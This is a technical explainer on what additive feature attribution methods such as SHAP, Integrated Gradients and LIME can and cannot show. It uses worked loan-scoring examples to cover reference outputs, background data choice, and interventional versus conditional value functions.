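# What additive feature attribution methods can and cannot claim about model outputs

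## Additive attributions and the claims made from them

Additive feature attribution methods explain one output of a predictive model by giving each input feature a number, so that the numbers add up to the difference between that output and a reference output. Data scientists use them on models too large to read directly, such as deep networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on a result from 1950s game theory. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, counted over 29 thousand citations of their paper on Google Scholar. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with dividing the difference between a model's expected output and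 its prediction among the features before SHAP existed.

Additive attributions are simple to read, but it is easy to infer too much from them. A bank analyst who sees "income: +0.20" beside a loan score might conclude that the model relies on income, that a pay cut would lower the applicant's score by 0.20, or that richer people repay more often. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

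A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number. Suppose a bank's model looks at only two features, income and debt, and returns these scores:

| | High debt | Low debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High income | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that past applicants fall evenly into the four cells, so that the average score is 0.45. A new applicant has a high income and low debt and gets 0.9. An additive attribution writes that score as

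$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the reference output and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. With the average score as the reference (SHAP's usual choice, the expected output), income and debt have to share a gap of 0.45. Additivity by itself leaves the division wide open: 0.45 and 0 would do, and so would 10 and −9.55.

To divide the gap sensibly, we need to know what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Most models cannot run on an incomplete application, so someone has to supply a rule, called the value function $v(S)$, that gives an output for every set $S$ of known features. It returns $f(x)$ when all features are known and the reference output when none are. For the bank, we can keep the known feature, fill in the other from past applicants, and average the model's outputs. This gives $v(\text{income}) = (0.3 + 0.9)/2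 = 0.60$ and $v(\text{debt}) = (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65$. Researchers disagree about whether the filled-in values should depend on the known ones, as they do in the conditional value function but not in the interventional one. Both functions give the same values here because income and debt are unrelated among past applicants.

### The Shapley value

Now let the features become known one at a time, and credit each with the change in $v$ when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

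| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.45, as they must. For $d$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

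Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ containing one feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both other features. Computing the sum requires $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is over a million sets for twenty features, so software usually estimates it by sampling or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

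The amount a feature adds can vary a lot with the order in which features are introduced. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on Lundberg and Lee's paper, gives an invented example of COVID-19 screening in which an analyst's estimate goes from 0.10 with no information to 0.98 after three facts: no cough, a fever and a positive swab. The fever adds 0.10 if the analyst learns of it first, but 0.03 if they learn of it right after the swab. Averaging the comment's figures over all six orders gives about 0.07 for the fever, 0.84 for the swab and −0.03 for the absence of a cough.

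They can also differ in sign. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, with the patient who has neither as the reference, fever adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. Its attribution is the average, +1, and so is cough's.

### What the uniqueness theorem settles

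Giving equal weight to every order in which features can be added is one of many ways to divide the gap between $f(x)$ and the reference output. Lundberg and Lee defend it by listing three properties that an attribution should have. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the reference output to add up to $f(x)$. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's, whichever other features are known, its attribution in the first model is at least as large as in the second.

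Consistency is the property that matters in practice. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) compares two decision trees. The first gives a raised output only when a patient has both fever and cough. The second does the same but adds a further increase for cough, so cough matters more in that tree. The standard importance measures in popular software packages nonetheless gave cough less importance in the second tree than in the first, while SHAP values did not.

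Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that, for a fixed rule about absent features, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with all three properties. This is not quite right as printed. Game theorists normally also require symmetry, under which two features that always add the same amount get the same attribution, and Lundberg and Lee took symmetry to follow from consistency. In a bachelor's thesis that supplies the proofs missing from the original paper, van Batenburg gives as a counterexample a procedure that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in $v$. This procedure has all three properties. But if $v$ is 3 with both of two features known, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, it gives 2 to one feature and 1 to the other, although the two are interchangeable. The Shapley value gives 1.5 to each.

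*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* goes further and proves that any weighting of the orders satisfies local accuracy and consistency. Unequal weights can be reasonable. For example, doctors almost always examine an injured arm before they order an x-ray, so an average that gives half its weight to the reverse order can understate what the examination contributes in practice. Adding symmetry to the conditions repairs the uniqueness result by making the Shapley value the only solution again (van Batenburg proves a version with the conditions restricted to features that are present). This repair does not change any computed SHAP values.

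The larger gap concerns the value function $v$, which the theorem takes as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list methods that retrain the model on every subset of features, average over inputs resembling the one at hand, draw each absent feature independently, or copy absent features from a single reference input. All of them compute Shapley values, but with different value functions, and their answers can be far apart. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this renders the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem does settle how to divide the total among the features once $v$ is chosen. But it offers no reason to choose one $v$ over another, so "SHAP is the unique method with these properties" cannot justify a particular set of numbers.

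### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients reaches an additive attribution without removing features one by one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference input $x'$, for instance a black image, and move in a straight line to the input $x$. Along the way they accumulate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes:

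$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered. The resulting attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The gradient at $x$ alone can miss a feature's effect. If the output rises from 0 to 1 and levels off before reaching $x$, the gradient at $x$ is zero even though the feature produced the whole rise. Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees.

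Integrated Gradients can also disagree with the Shapley value when both use the same reference input. One example is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value attributes 1/2 to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

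LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a linear model with few terms around one input. It deletes random pieces of the input (words of a text, patches of an image), runs $f$ on each altered version, and fits the linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, which requires the linear model to track $f$ near this input but not elsewhere. Because the linear model is an approximation, its coefficients need not add up exactly to the output, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

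### Five kinds of claim

The literature describes attributions in words that leave a lot open. Sundararajan and Najmi write that they show how "influential" a feature was to a loan decision, Ribeiro and colleagues speak of symptoms that "led to" a prediction of flu, and Lundberg and Lee call each attribution an "effect". A reader could take any of those words in at least five ways:

| Kind of claim | Said of the loan score |
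| --- | --- |
| Contribution | Income accounts for +0.20 of the gap between this score and the expected score. |
| Use | The score depends on income. |
| Direction | A higher income would raise the score. |
| Change | Moving this applicant's income from high to low would lower the score by 0.50. |
| World | Having a higher income causes people to repay their loans. |

Each claim in the table needs more support than the one above it. A contribution claim, such as +0.20, follows by arithmetic from the applicant's score, the reference output, the value function and the rule for splitting the gap. Anyone who makes the claim should report all four, because a different choice can produce a different number for the same applicant and model.

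A use claim drops the reference and is about $f$ itself. The claim that the score uses income, for example, means that there are two inputs that differ only in income and get different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues drew a conclusion of this sort about a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME put weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic, and they judged that nobody should trust it. The opposite claim, that the score ignores income, is stronger because it has to hold at every input. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the value function, which complicates the common practice of inferring from a zero that the score ignores a feature. The zero concerns the model's accuracy if the value function is built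 on prediction error, and the model's output if it is built on the output.

A claim about direction also requires a sign. A model that depends on income can respond to it differently at different levels of debt, so the claim requires comparing scores at lower and higher incomes with debt held fixed. It also matters whether the claim is about this applicant or all applicants. In the bank's table, the score rises with income in both columns, so the two versions agree.

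A change claim also states how much the output changes when an input goes from one specified value to another. In the table of scores, an applicant with low debt scores 0.9 with a high income and 0.4 with a low one, a difference of 0.50. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) distinguishes this reading from the looser notion of importance, and describes it as using Shapley values to assess which changes to the data would change the prediction most. A rejected applicant who asks what to do differently wants a change claim.

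Someone with unlimited access to $f$ could check all four of these claims by running it, but could not check the world claim that way. Whether income causes repayment is a fact about borrowers, and a model can predict well from features that do not cause the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example involving diabetes. High values of one feature go with a lower predicted probability of the disease, although the feature's only link to diabetes runs through a collider, a third variable with causal arrows pointing into it from both sides. In another dataset, a feature that does protect against the disease could produce the same pattern. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what causes what among the patients.

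## Why the reference point is the expected output

The value function settles which reference output an additive attribution uses. With no feature known, the rule from the bank example keeps nothing of the applicant, fills in both income and debt from past applicants, and averages the model's scores. The result is the same for every applicant:

$$v(\varnothing) = E[f(X)].$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn at random from the background data, the set of inputs we average over. The interventional and conditional value functions agree when no features are known, because they differ only in how they use the known features.

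As the features become known one at a time, their credits are the successive steps from $E[f(X)]$ to $f(x)$. The steps have the same total in every order, so the averages over orders have that total too:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

To compute this reference, the expected output, we run the model on every background input and average the results. This is a different quantity from the score of the average applicant, $f(E[X])$, which we get by setting every feature to its mean and running the model once. The expected output is also the better guess at the score of an applicant we know nothing about, in the sense that no other constant has a smaller average squared error over the background data.

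### A feature at its mean

Take a model with one feature and output $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose that $x$ is equally often 0, 3 or 6 in the background data. The outputs are 0, 9 and 36, so the expected output is 15. The mean of $x$ is 3, and the output there is 9. With only one feature, that feature gets the whole gap:

| $x$ | Output | Attribution (output minus 15) | Output minus 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
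| 0 | 0 | −15 | −9 |
| 3 | 9 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | +21 | +27 |

A feature at its mean gets an attribution of −6. At $x = 3.5$, which is above the mean, the output is 12.25 and the attribution is −2.75. The attribution changes sign at $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.87, where the output equals the expected output.

So a negative attribution does not show that the feature is below its mean. It also does not show that lowering the feature would raise the output, since lowering $x$ from 3.5 would lower the output further.

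The difference between 15 and 9 is the variance of $x$, which is 6. More generally, if a function curves upward, its expected output is at least as high as its output at the mean input (Jensen's inequality). The inequality reverses if the function curves downward. Suppose a loan score depends only on income and rises more slowly as income grows. An applicant with the mean income would get a positive attribution for income.

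The same reversal occurs in a model from *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). The paper simulates data from a sum of five terms, one of which is the cube of a feature spread evenly between −1 and 2, and uses the midpoint, 0.5, as the reference input. When the feature equals 1, its cube exceeds the midpoint's cube by 0.875, so the feature gets an attribution of +0.875. But the cube averages 1.25 over the whole range, because the high values pull the average up, so the same feature value would get −0.25 against the expected output.

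### Models that hide the difference

In a linear model, $f(x) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i$, it makes no difference whether we average the inputs first or the outputs afterwards. The expected output equals the output at the mean input, and with the interventional value function each attribution is the coefficient times the distance from the feature's mean:

$$\phi_i = b_i\,(x_i - E[X_i]).$$

In a linear model, a feature at its mean always gets zero attribution, and if we know the sign of the coefficient, the sign of the attribution shows which side of the mean the feature lies on. Neither is true for $x^2$, though someone who learned to read attributions on a linear model could easily assume that both always hold.

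Products of independent features hide the difference as well. If $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the two features are independent in the background data, then $E[X_1 X_2] = E[X_1]E[X_2]$, and the attribution of $x_1$ comes out as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1 - E[X_1])\,(x_2 + E[X_2])$$

whether we compare with the background data or with the mean input. An interaction between features is therefore not enough to separate the two references, and someone who checks the matter on a simple product will find nothing. If the features are dependent, the expected output differs from the output at the mean input by their covariance. The square is an extreme case of this, as it multiplies a feature by an exact copy of itself.

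Independent features do show the difference once one of them enters through a curve. Feng and colleagues work out the attributions for a model containing $x_1 x_2^2$ with a single reference input. Keep just that term, let $x_1$ be equally often 0 or 2, and let $x_2$ be equally often 0, 3 or 6, independently of $x_1$. For the input (2, 3), whose output is 18, their formula and its average over the background data give:

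| Compared with | Reference output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean input (1, 3) | 9 | +9 | 0 |
| Background data | 15 | +12 | −9 |

Both attributions change, and the attribution for $x_2$, which is exactly at its mean, goes from zero to −9. Shifting the starting point cannot convert one set of attributions into the other.

### Probability or log-odds

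Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, and then convert them to a probability. The conversion is nonlinear, so averaging the log-odds and then converting generally gives a different result from averaging the probabilities.

Suppose half the background data has log-odds 0 and the other half has log-odds 4. The expected log-odds is 2. The probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, so the expected probability is 0.74. An input with log-odds 1.5 has probability 0.82, so its attributions sum to −0.5 in log-odds but to +0.08 in probability. If the model has only one feature, that feature's attribution is negative on one scale and positive on the other, for the same model, input and background data.

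Both numbers are correct. The model ranks inputs in the same order on both scales, so its decisions give no reason to prefer either. Probabilities are easier for most readers, while log-odds suit a model that adds its terms in log-odds, such as a logistic regression. Because a logistic regression is linear in log-odds, its expected output equals its output at the mean input on that scale, but the two generally differ in probability.

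Relabelling a log-odds chart with probabilities gives the wrong reference point. The expected log-odds of 2 converts to a probability of 0.88, but the expected probability is 0.74. Anyone who wants attributions in probabilities has to compute them from the model's probability outputs.

### Comparing with a single average input

Analysts can use the output at the mean input as their reference by replacing every absent feature with its mean. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean among the common choices. With this reference, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(E[X])$, the difference between the output for a particular input and the output at the mean input. The method is fine if the analyst wants to explain that difference. It also takes little compute, since each set of known features needs one run of the model, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes. The same paper warns that tabular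 data rarely has a neutral reference input, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally alter the attributions.

A mean input may also be impossible. The bank model's table has entries for low and high incomes but none for an income halfway between them. If a feature records whether someone is female as 0 or 1, its mean could be 0.5, a value no individual has. A decision tree trained on zeros and ones will still return an output for 0.5, but that output depends on where the training software put the split. If a population consists of two separate groups, the mean of a numerical feature can fall in the gap between them, where the model had no training examples and its output is an extrapolation.

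For some inputs, a mean is a more sensible single reference than zero. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physical equations and take whole fields as input, such as the permeability of rock at every point. Those equations do not allow a permeability of zero, so the paper recommends replacing absent values in such a field with a mean. Its own baseline is the mean of the sample being explained, which preserves the sample's total mass.

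On two test problems, changing the baseline from zero to the sample's mean made no meaningful difference to the paper's faithfulness scores. This is only limited evidence that the choice of baseline doesn't matter, because each baseline had its own explainer and its own reference, so both could score well while producing different attributions. The paper cautions that attribution maps from different baselines need not be correlated.

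### An average of many comparisons

Attributions against background data are themselves averages of attributions against single inputs. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove this for the interventional value function. Let $\phi_i(x, r)$ be the Shapley value of feature $i$ when every absent feature takes its value from one reference input $r$. Then

$$\phi_i(x) = E_R\bigl[\phi_i(x, R)\bigr],$$

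where $R$ is drawn from the background data. The proof is short. The interventional value function is the average, over reference inputs, of the value functions that use one reference input each. Shapley values are weighted sums of values of $v$, so averaging the value functions averages the Shapley values. The conditional value function doesn't fit this form, because the pool of inputs it draws on changes with the set of known features.

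For $x^2$, the output at $x = 3$ differs from the outputs at $x = 0$, 3 and 6 by +9, 0 and −27, respectively. The average difference is −6, as before.

The bank's applicant with a high income and low debt provides an example with two features. There are four equally common kinds of past applicant to compare with:

| Compared with a past applicant who has | Gap | Income | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
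| Low income, high debt | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| High income, low debt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Income's +0.20 is an average over comparisons with past applicants, and no single comparison gives that value. Half the past applicants have the same income as the new applicant, and in comparisons with them income's attribution is zero.

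Merrick and Taly argue that analysts should look at the spread of these comparisons before relying on the average, since positive and negative attributions can cancel. In their clearest example, a model of hourly bicycle rentals predicted 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening, compared with an expected output of 151. The hour of the day had the largest attribution of all five features, ignoring sign, in more than 60% of the single comparisons. But its average attribution was only +3, while temperature's was +47, so the averages alone make the hour seem hardly to matter.

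They then grouped the reference inputs by the attributions they produced. The hour's attribution was +140 against one group, which averaged 28 rentals, and −247 against another, which averaged 375. Presumably the first group consists mostly of night hours and the second of rush hours. An evening hour is busier than the night and quieter than the rush, which the average attribution of +3 does not show. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the individual comparisons and reporting their variance or interquartile range (the span of the middle half). Grouping is another option, though they chose the number of groups arbitrarily.

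Writing the attribution as an average also makes its sampling error easy to estimate. With $N$ randomly drawn reference inputs, a 95% confidence interval is the mean attribution plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations. With 100 reference inputs, the interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15, so the sign was unclear. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

This interval can't replace the spread, because only the interval shrinks as $N$ grows. A very precise +3 would still be an average of large attributions with opposite signs.

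### Choosing the background data

Because the attributions average over the background data, a different background can change them completely. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, a notebook in the software's documentation, shows this with a model loosely inspired by the Titanic, in which everyone who is young or female survives and all adult men die. The notebook explains the prediction for a young boy, whose output is 1, against four backgrounds:

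| Background data | Expected output | Young | Not female |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the training data | 0.76 | +0.385 | −0.145 |
| Those who died (adult men) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Those who survived | 1 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The boy's age gets the whole attribution when the reference is the adult men, because he differs from them only in age. When the reference is the survivors, there is no gap to explain, yet the two features still get attributions of opposite sign. The −0.145 for his sex in the top row is negative because knowing his sex lowers the expected output when his age is still unknown. It does not mean that he would have had a higher output as a girl, since the output is 1 either way.

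The background should be a set of inputs that the reader wants to compare with. Merrick and Taly give the example of an essay graded B+, where a comparison with A− essays may be more useful than one with all essays. They also considered a high-income borrower whom a loan-default model had rejected with a predicted risk of 0.28. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00 when the background was all applicants, whose expected output was 0.14. The attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the background was accepted applicants, whose expected output was 0.05.

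Merrick and Taly say that the zeros would mislead people into thinking these features unimportant for the rejection. A fairer description is that the zeros are correct for a comparison with all applicants, but that this comparison is of little use to someone who wants to know what separates them from the people who got a loan. Some of the increase in the attributions is automatic, because their total had to rise by 0.09 when the expected output fell by 0.09.

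A background that gives unrealistic inputs as much weight as realistic ones can produce stranger results. Merrick and Taly explained a low score from a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. When they drew each reference value uniformly from its possible range, capital gains had an attribution of −0.79 and every other feature had one between −0.03 and +0.04. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Uniform draws gave almost every reference input a capital gain, so the explanation compared this person with a population unlike the one in the data. With the actual data as background, the attribution to capital gains was −0.03.

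Counterfactual SHAP is a variant of SHAP for people who want to overturn a decision. Its background data are counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the explained input that get the other decision. Its developers propose a score for how well attributions serve this purpose, and report that their method beats existing ones by that score on public datasets with tree ensembles. Because they designed the score and the method for the same purpose, the result shows that the method does what they intended, but it is weaker evidence that applicants would be better off with it.

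Even with such a background, attributions don't measure how the score would change if a feature changed. Suppose the bank accepts only scores above 0.8, and an applicant with a low income and high debt scores 0.2. The only applicants it accepts have a high income and low debt, and they score 0.9. Against that background, income gets −0.30 and debt gets −0.40. But raising income alone would add 0.10 to the applicant's score, and lowering debt alone would add 0.20, so the applicant would need to do both to be accepted.

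According to *RelShap* (2026), choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the background has negligible impact as long as the two have similar distributions. The paper warns about backgrounds that differ substantially from the training data, including ones that someone has deliberately skewed to distort the explanation.

Even a well-chosen population can give unstable attributions if the software samples too few rows from it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on fixed models and inputs with a new background sample of 100 rows each time, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. For one applicant whom a credit model confidently rejected, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Background sampling may not explain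 all of this difference, because the software also samples which sets of features to evaluate, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control that step.

A common way to reduce computation is to replace the background with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made runs agree more closely with each other, but that the attributions could diverge sharply from those computed with the full background. The $x^2$ example suggests one reason, which is that runs can agree because they share the same wrong reference output. If each centre is the plain average of its cluster, a single cluster reduces the background to the mean input, and the reference output is 9. Two clusters, one holding 0 and the other holding 3 and 6, give 13.5. The reference output returns to 15 only with three clusters.

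### Wording a contribution claim

*OperatorSHAP* advises researchers to report the baseline with the attribution, and the same advice applies to the background data and the output's scale. "Income raised the score by 0.20 compared with the average applicant" uses the wrong reference point and sounds like a claim about the effect of changing income. A correct version for the bank's applicant would be "On the model's 0-to-1 score, and compared with all past applicants, income accounts for +0.20 of the 0.45 gap between this applicant's score and the expected score." The method section should add that the numbers are Shapley values with the interventional value function.

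A sentence that reports an attribution has to state the scale, because readers can't infer it from the sign. In the log-odds example with one feature, an analyst could truthfully write that the feature accounts for a gap of −0.5 from the expected log-odds or a gap of +0.08 from the expected probability.

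## How the treatment of absent features changes what an attribution says

Two analysts can agree on the model, the input, the background data and the output's scale, and still compute different attributions. They also have to decide how to fill in the absent features once some features are known. The interventional value function ignores the known values when it fills in the rest:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

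Here $x_S$ is the known part of the input, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the absent features in a randomly drawn row of the background data. The conditional value function averages only over inputs that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose half of the bank's past applicants have low debt, but 80% of those with a high income do. When we know only that a new applicant has a high income, the interventional value function still weights the two debt levels equally and returns 0.60. The conditional value function returns 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78.

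If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the absent ones. The two averages are then equal for every $S$, so they give the same Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey write that the Shapley values differ whenever the features are dependent. This is slightly too strong, because a constant model has Shapley values of zero under either average.

The interventional value function keeps the dependence among the absent features, because it takes them all from one row. Drawing each absent feature separately is a different method, and it can change even the expected output. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, $f = x_1 x_2$, and the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The expected output is 0.5 over real rows, but 0.25 if we draw the features separately.

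Papers also call interventional attributions "marginal", "unconditional" or "off-manifold", and conditional ones "observational" or "on-manifold". "SHAP" on its own can mean either kind. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional kind, but notes that some of the literature uses it for the interventional kind.

### What SHAP software computes

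Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, which is hard to compute because every set of known features has its own conditional distribution. They offered two optional simplifications. Assuming independent features turns the conditional average into the interventional one. Assuming a linear model as well allows the absent features to be replaced with their means. Kernel SHAP, their estimator for arbitrary models, assumes independence, so in practice it computes interventional attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) reports that the SHAP documentation describes the interventional expectation as an approximation to the conditional one.

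Most current software is interventional too, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) can compute conditional attributions. Herren and Hahn (2022) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that users of the SHAP library are choosing between the two kinds of attribution whether or not they know it.

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, has an interventional option and a "path-dependent" one. When the tree splits on an absent feature, the path-dependent option follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that this implicitly assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution need not match the data, so the path-dependent option only roughly approximates the conditional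 value function.

### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. The features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At the point to be explained, (1, 1), the output is 1, while the expected output is 0. The average of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $0.8\,x_1$, which is 0.8 here.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
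| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional attributions:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8 - 0) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.8)\bigr] = 0.6.$$

The interventional attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, whereas the conditional value function gives 40% of the gap between the output and the expected output to $x_1$, which the model never uses. It can give $x_1$ a nonzero attribution even when there is no gap, as at (1, 0), where $x_1$ gets +0.4 and $x_2$ gets −0.4.

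*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme example with two binary features that are always equal. The model returns one of the features, but conditional attributions give each feature half of the difference between the model's output and its average output. The paper concludes that a non-zero conditional attribution does not imply that the model depends on that feature.

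A non-zero interventional attribution implies that the model $f$ uses the feature, meaning that changing the feature alone can change the output. If $f$ ignores feature $i$, then replacing the explained input's value of $i$ with a background value never changes the output. Then $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, so every term in the Shapley formula is zero. If the attribution isn't zero, the calculation must therefore include two inputs that differ only in feature $i$ and get different outputs. This holds for exact attributions, but an estimate from sampled sets of features can be slightly off zero by chance. A zero attribution does not show that $f$ ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

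*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) also proves that adding an unused feature to the list leaves the interventional attributions of all the other features unchanged.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't support claims that a model uses a feature as well as the interventional option does. It gives zero to a feature that no tree splits on, but it can give a nonzero value to a feature that a tree splits on even if the output doesn't depend on it. Suppose two binary features are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 80% of training rows. The tree splits on $x_1$ first, then splits on $x_2$ in both branches and returns $x_2$. At (1, 1), learning $x_1$ first raises the path-dependent value from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning it after $x_2$ changes nothing. The average of these two changes is 0.15, so $x_1$ gets +0.15.

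### The case for breaking the dependence

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional value function by distinguishing an applicant's real features from the numbers fed into the model. An applicant's real income and debt may influence each other or share a cause, but the numbers fed into the model affect its output and not one another. If we set some inputs by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, the average output is $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. In the notation of causal inference this is $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where $Y$ is the model's output and "do" marks a value that is set rather than observed. We can compute it without knowing the causal relationships among applicants' real features.

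On this view, the quantity that Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the correct one, and estimating the conditional average more accurately makes SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated normal data and smartphone sensor recordings. They took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and the interventional attributions had smaller errors. This is weak evidence for their position, because in a linear model that product is the interventional attribution. The experiments do show that the two methods can disagree substantially on real data.

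Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression on 442 patients with ten features. The fitting procedure set seven coefficients to zero, so the model did not use those features, but their conditional attributions were not zero. They worry that in a fairness review, a company that has removed a protected feature from its model might still see a large attribution for it and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

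They also describe a practical problem with estimating conditional averages directly from the data. Suppose no other row shares any of a patient's exact values. Once we know one of those values, the only matching row is the patient's own, so the first feature added always gets the whole gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give body mass index and sex identical attributions. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but someone has to decide how close they must be, and the attributions change with that decision.

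Better estimators have appeared since then, including those in *shapr*, but uncertainty has been harder to quantify. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives confidence intervals for a conditional measure of a feature's importance across a population. It reports finding no earlier method with valid large-sample intervals for the conditional case.

### The objection about unrealistic inputs

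Breaking the dependence between features requires running the model on combinations that may never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, gives the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If we fix the first two and draw the third from the background data, almost every resulting input violates that relationship. The training data contains no such inputs, so the attributions depend on outputs that the model has extrapolated.

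*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes the same problem for images. An image classifier might tend to output "dog" for images with many random black pixels. If we black out pixels to represent absent features, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a real picture of a dog.

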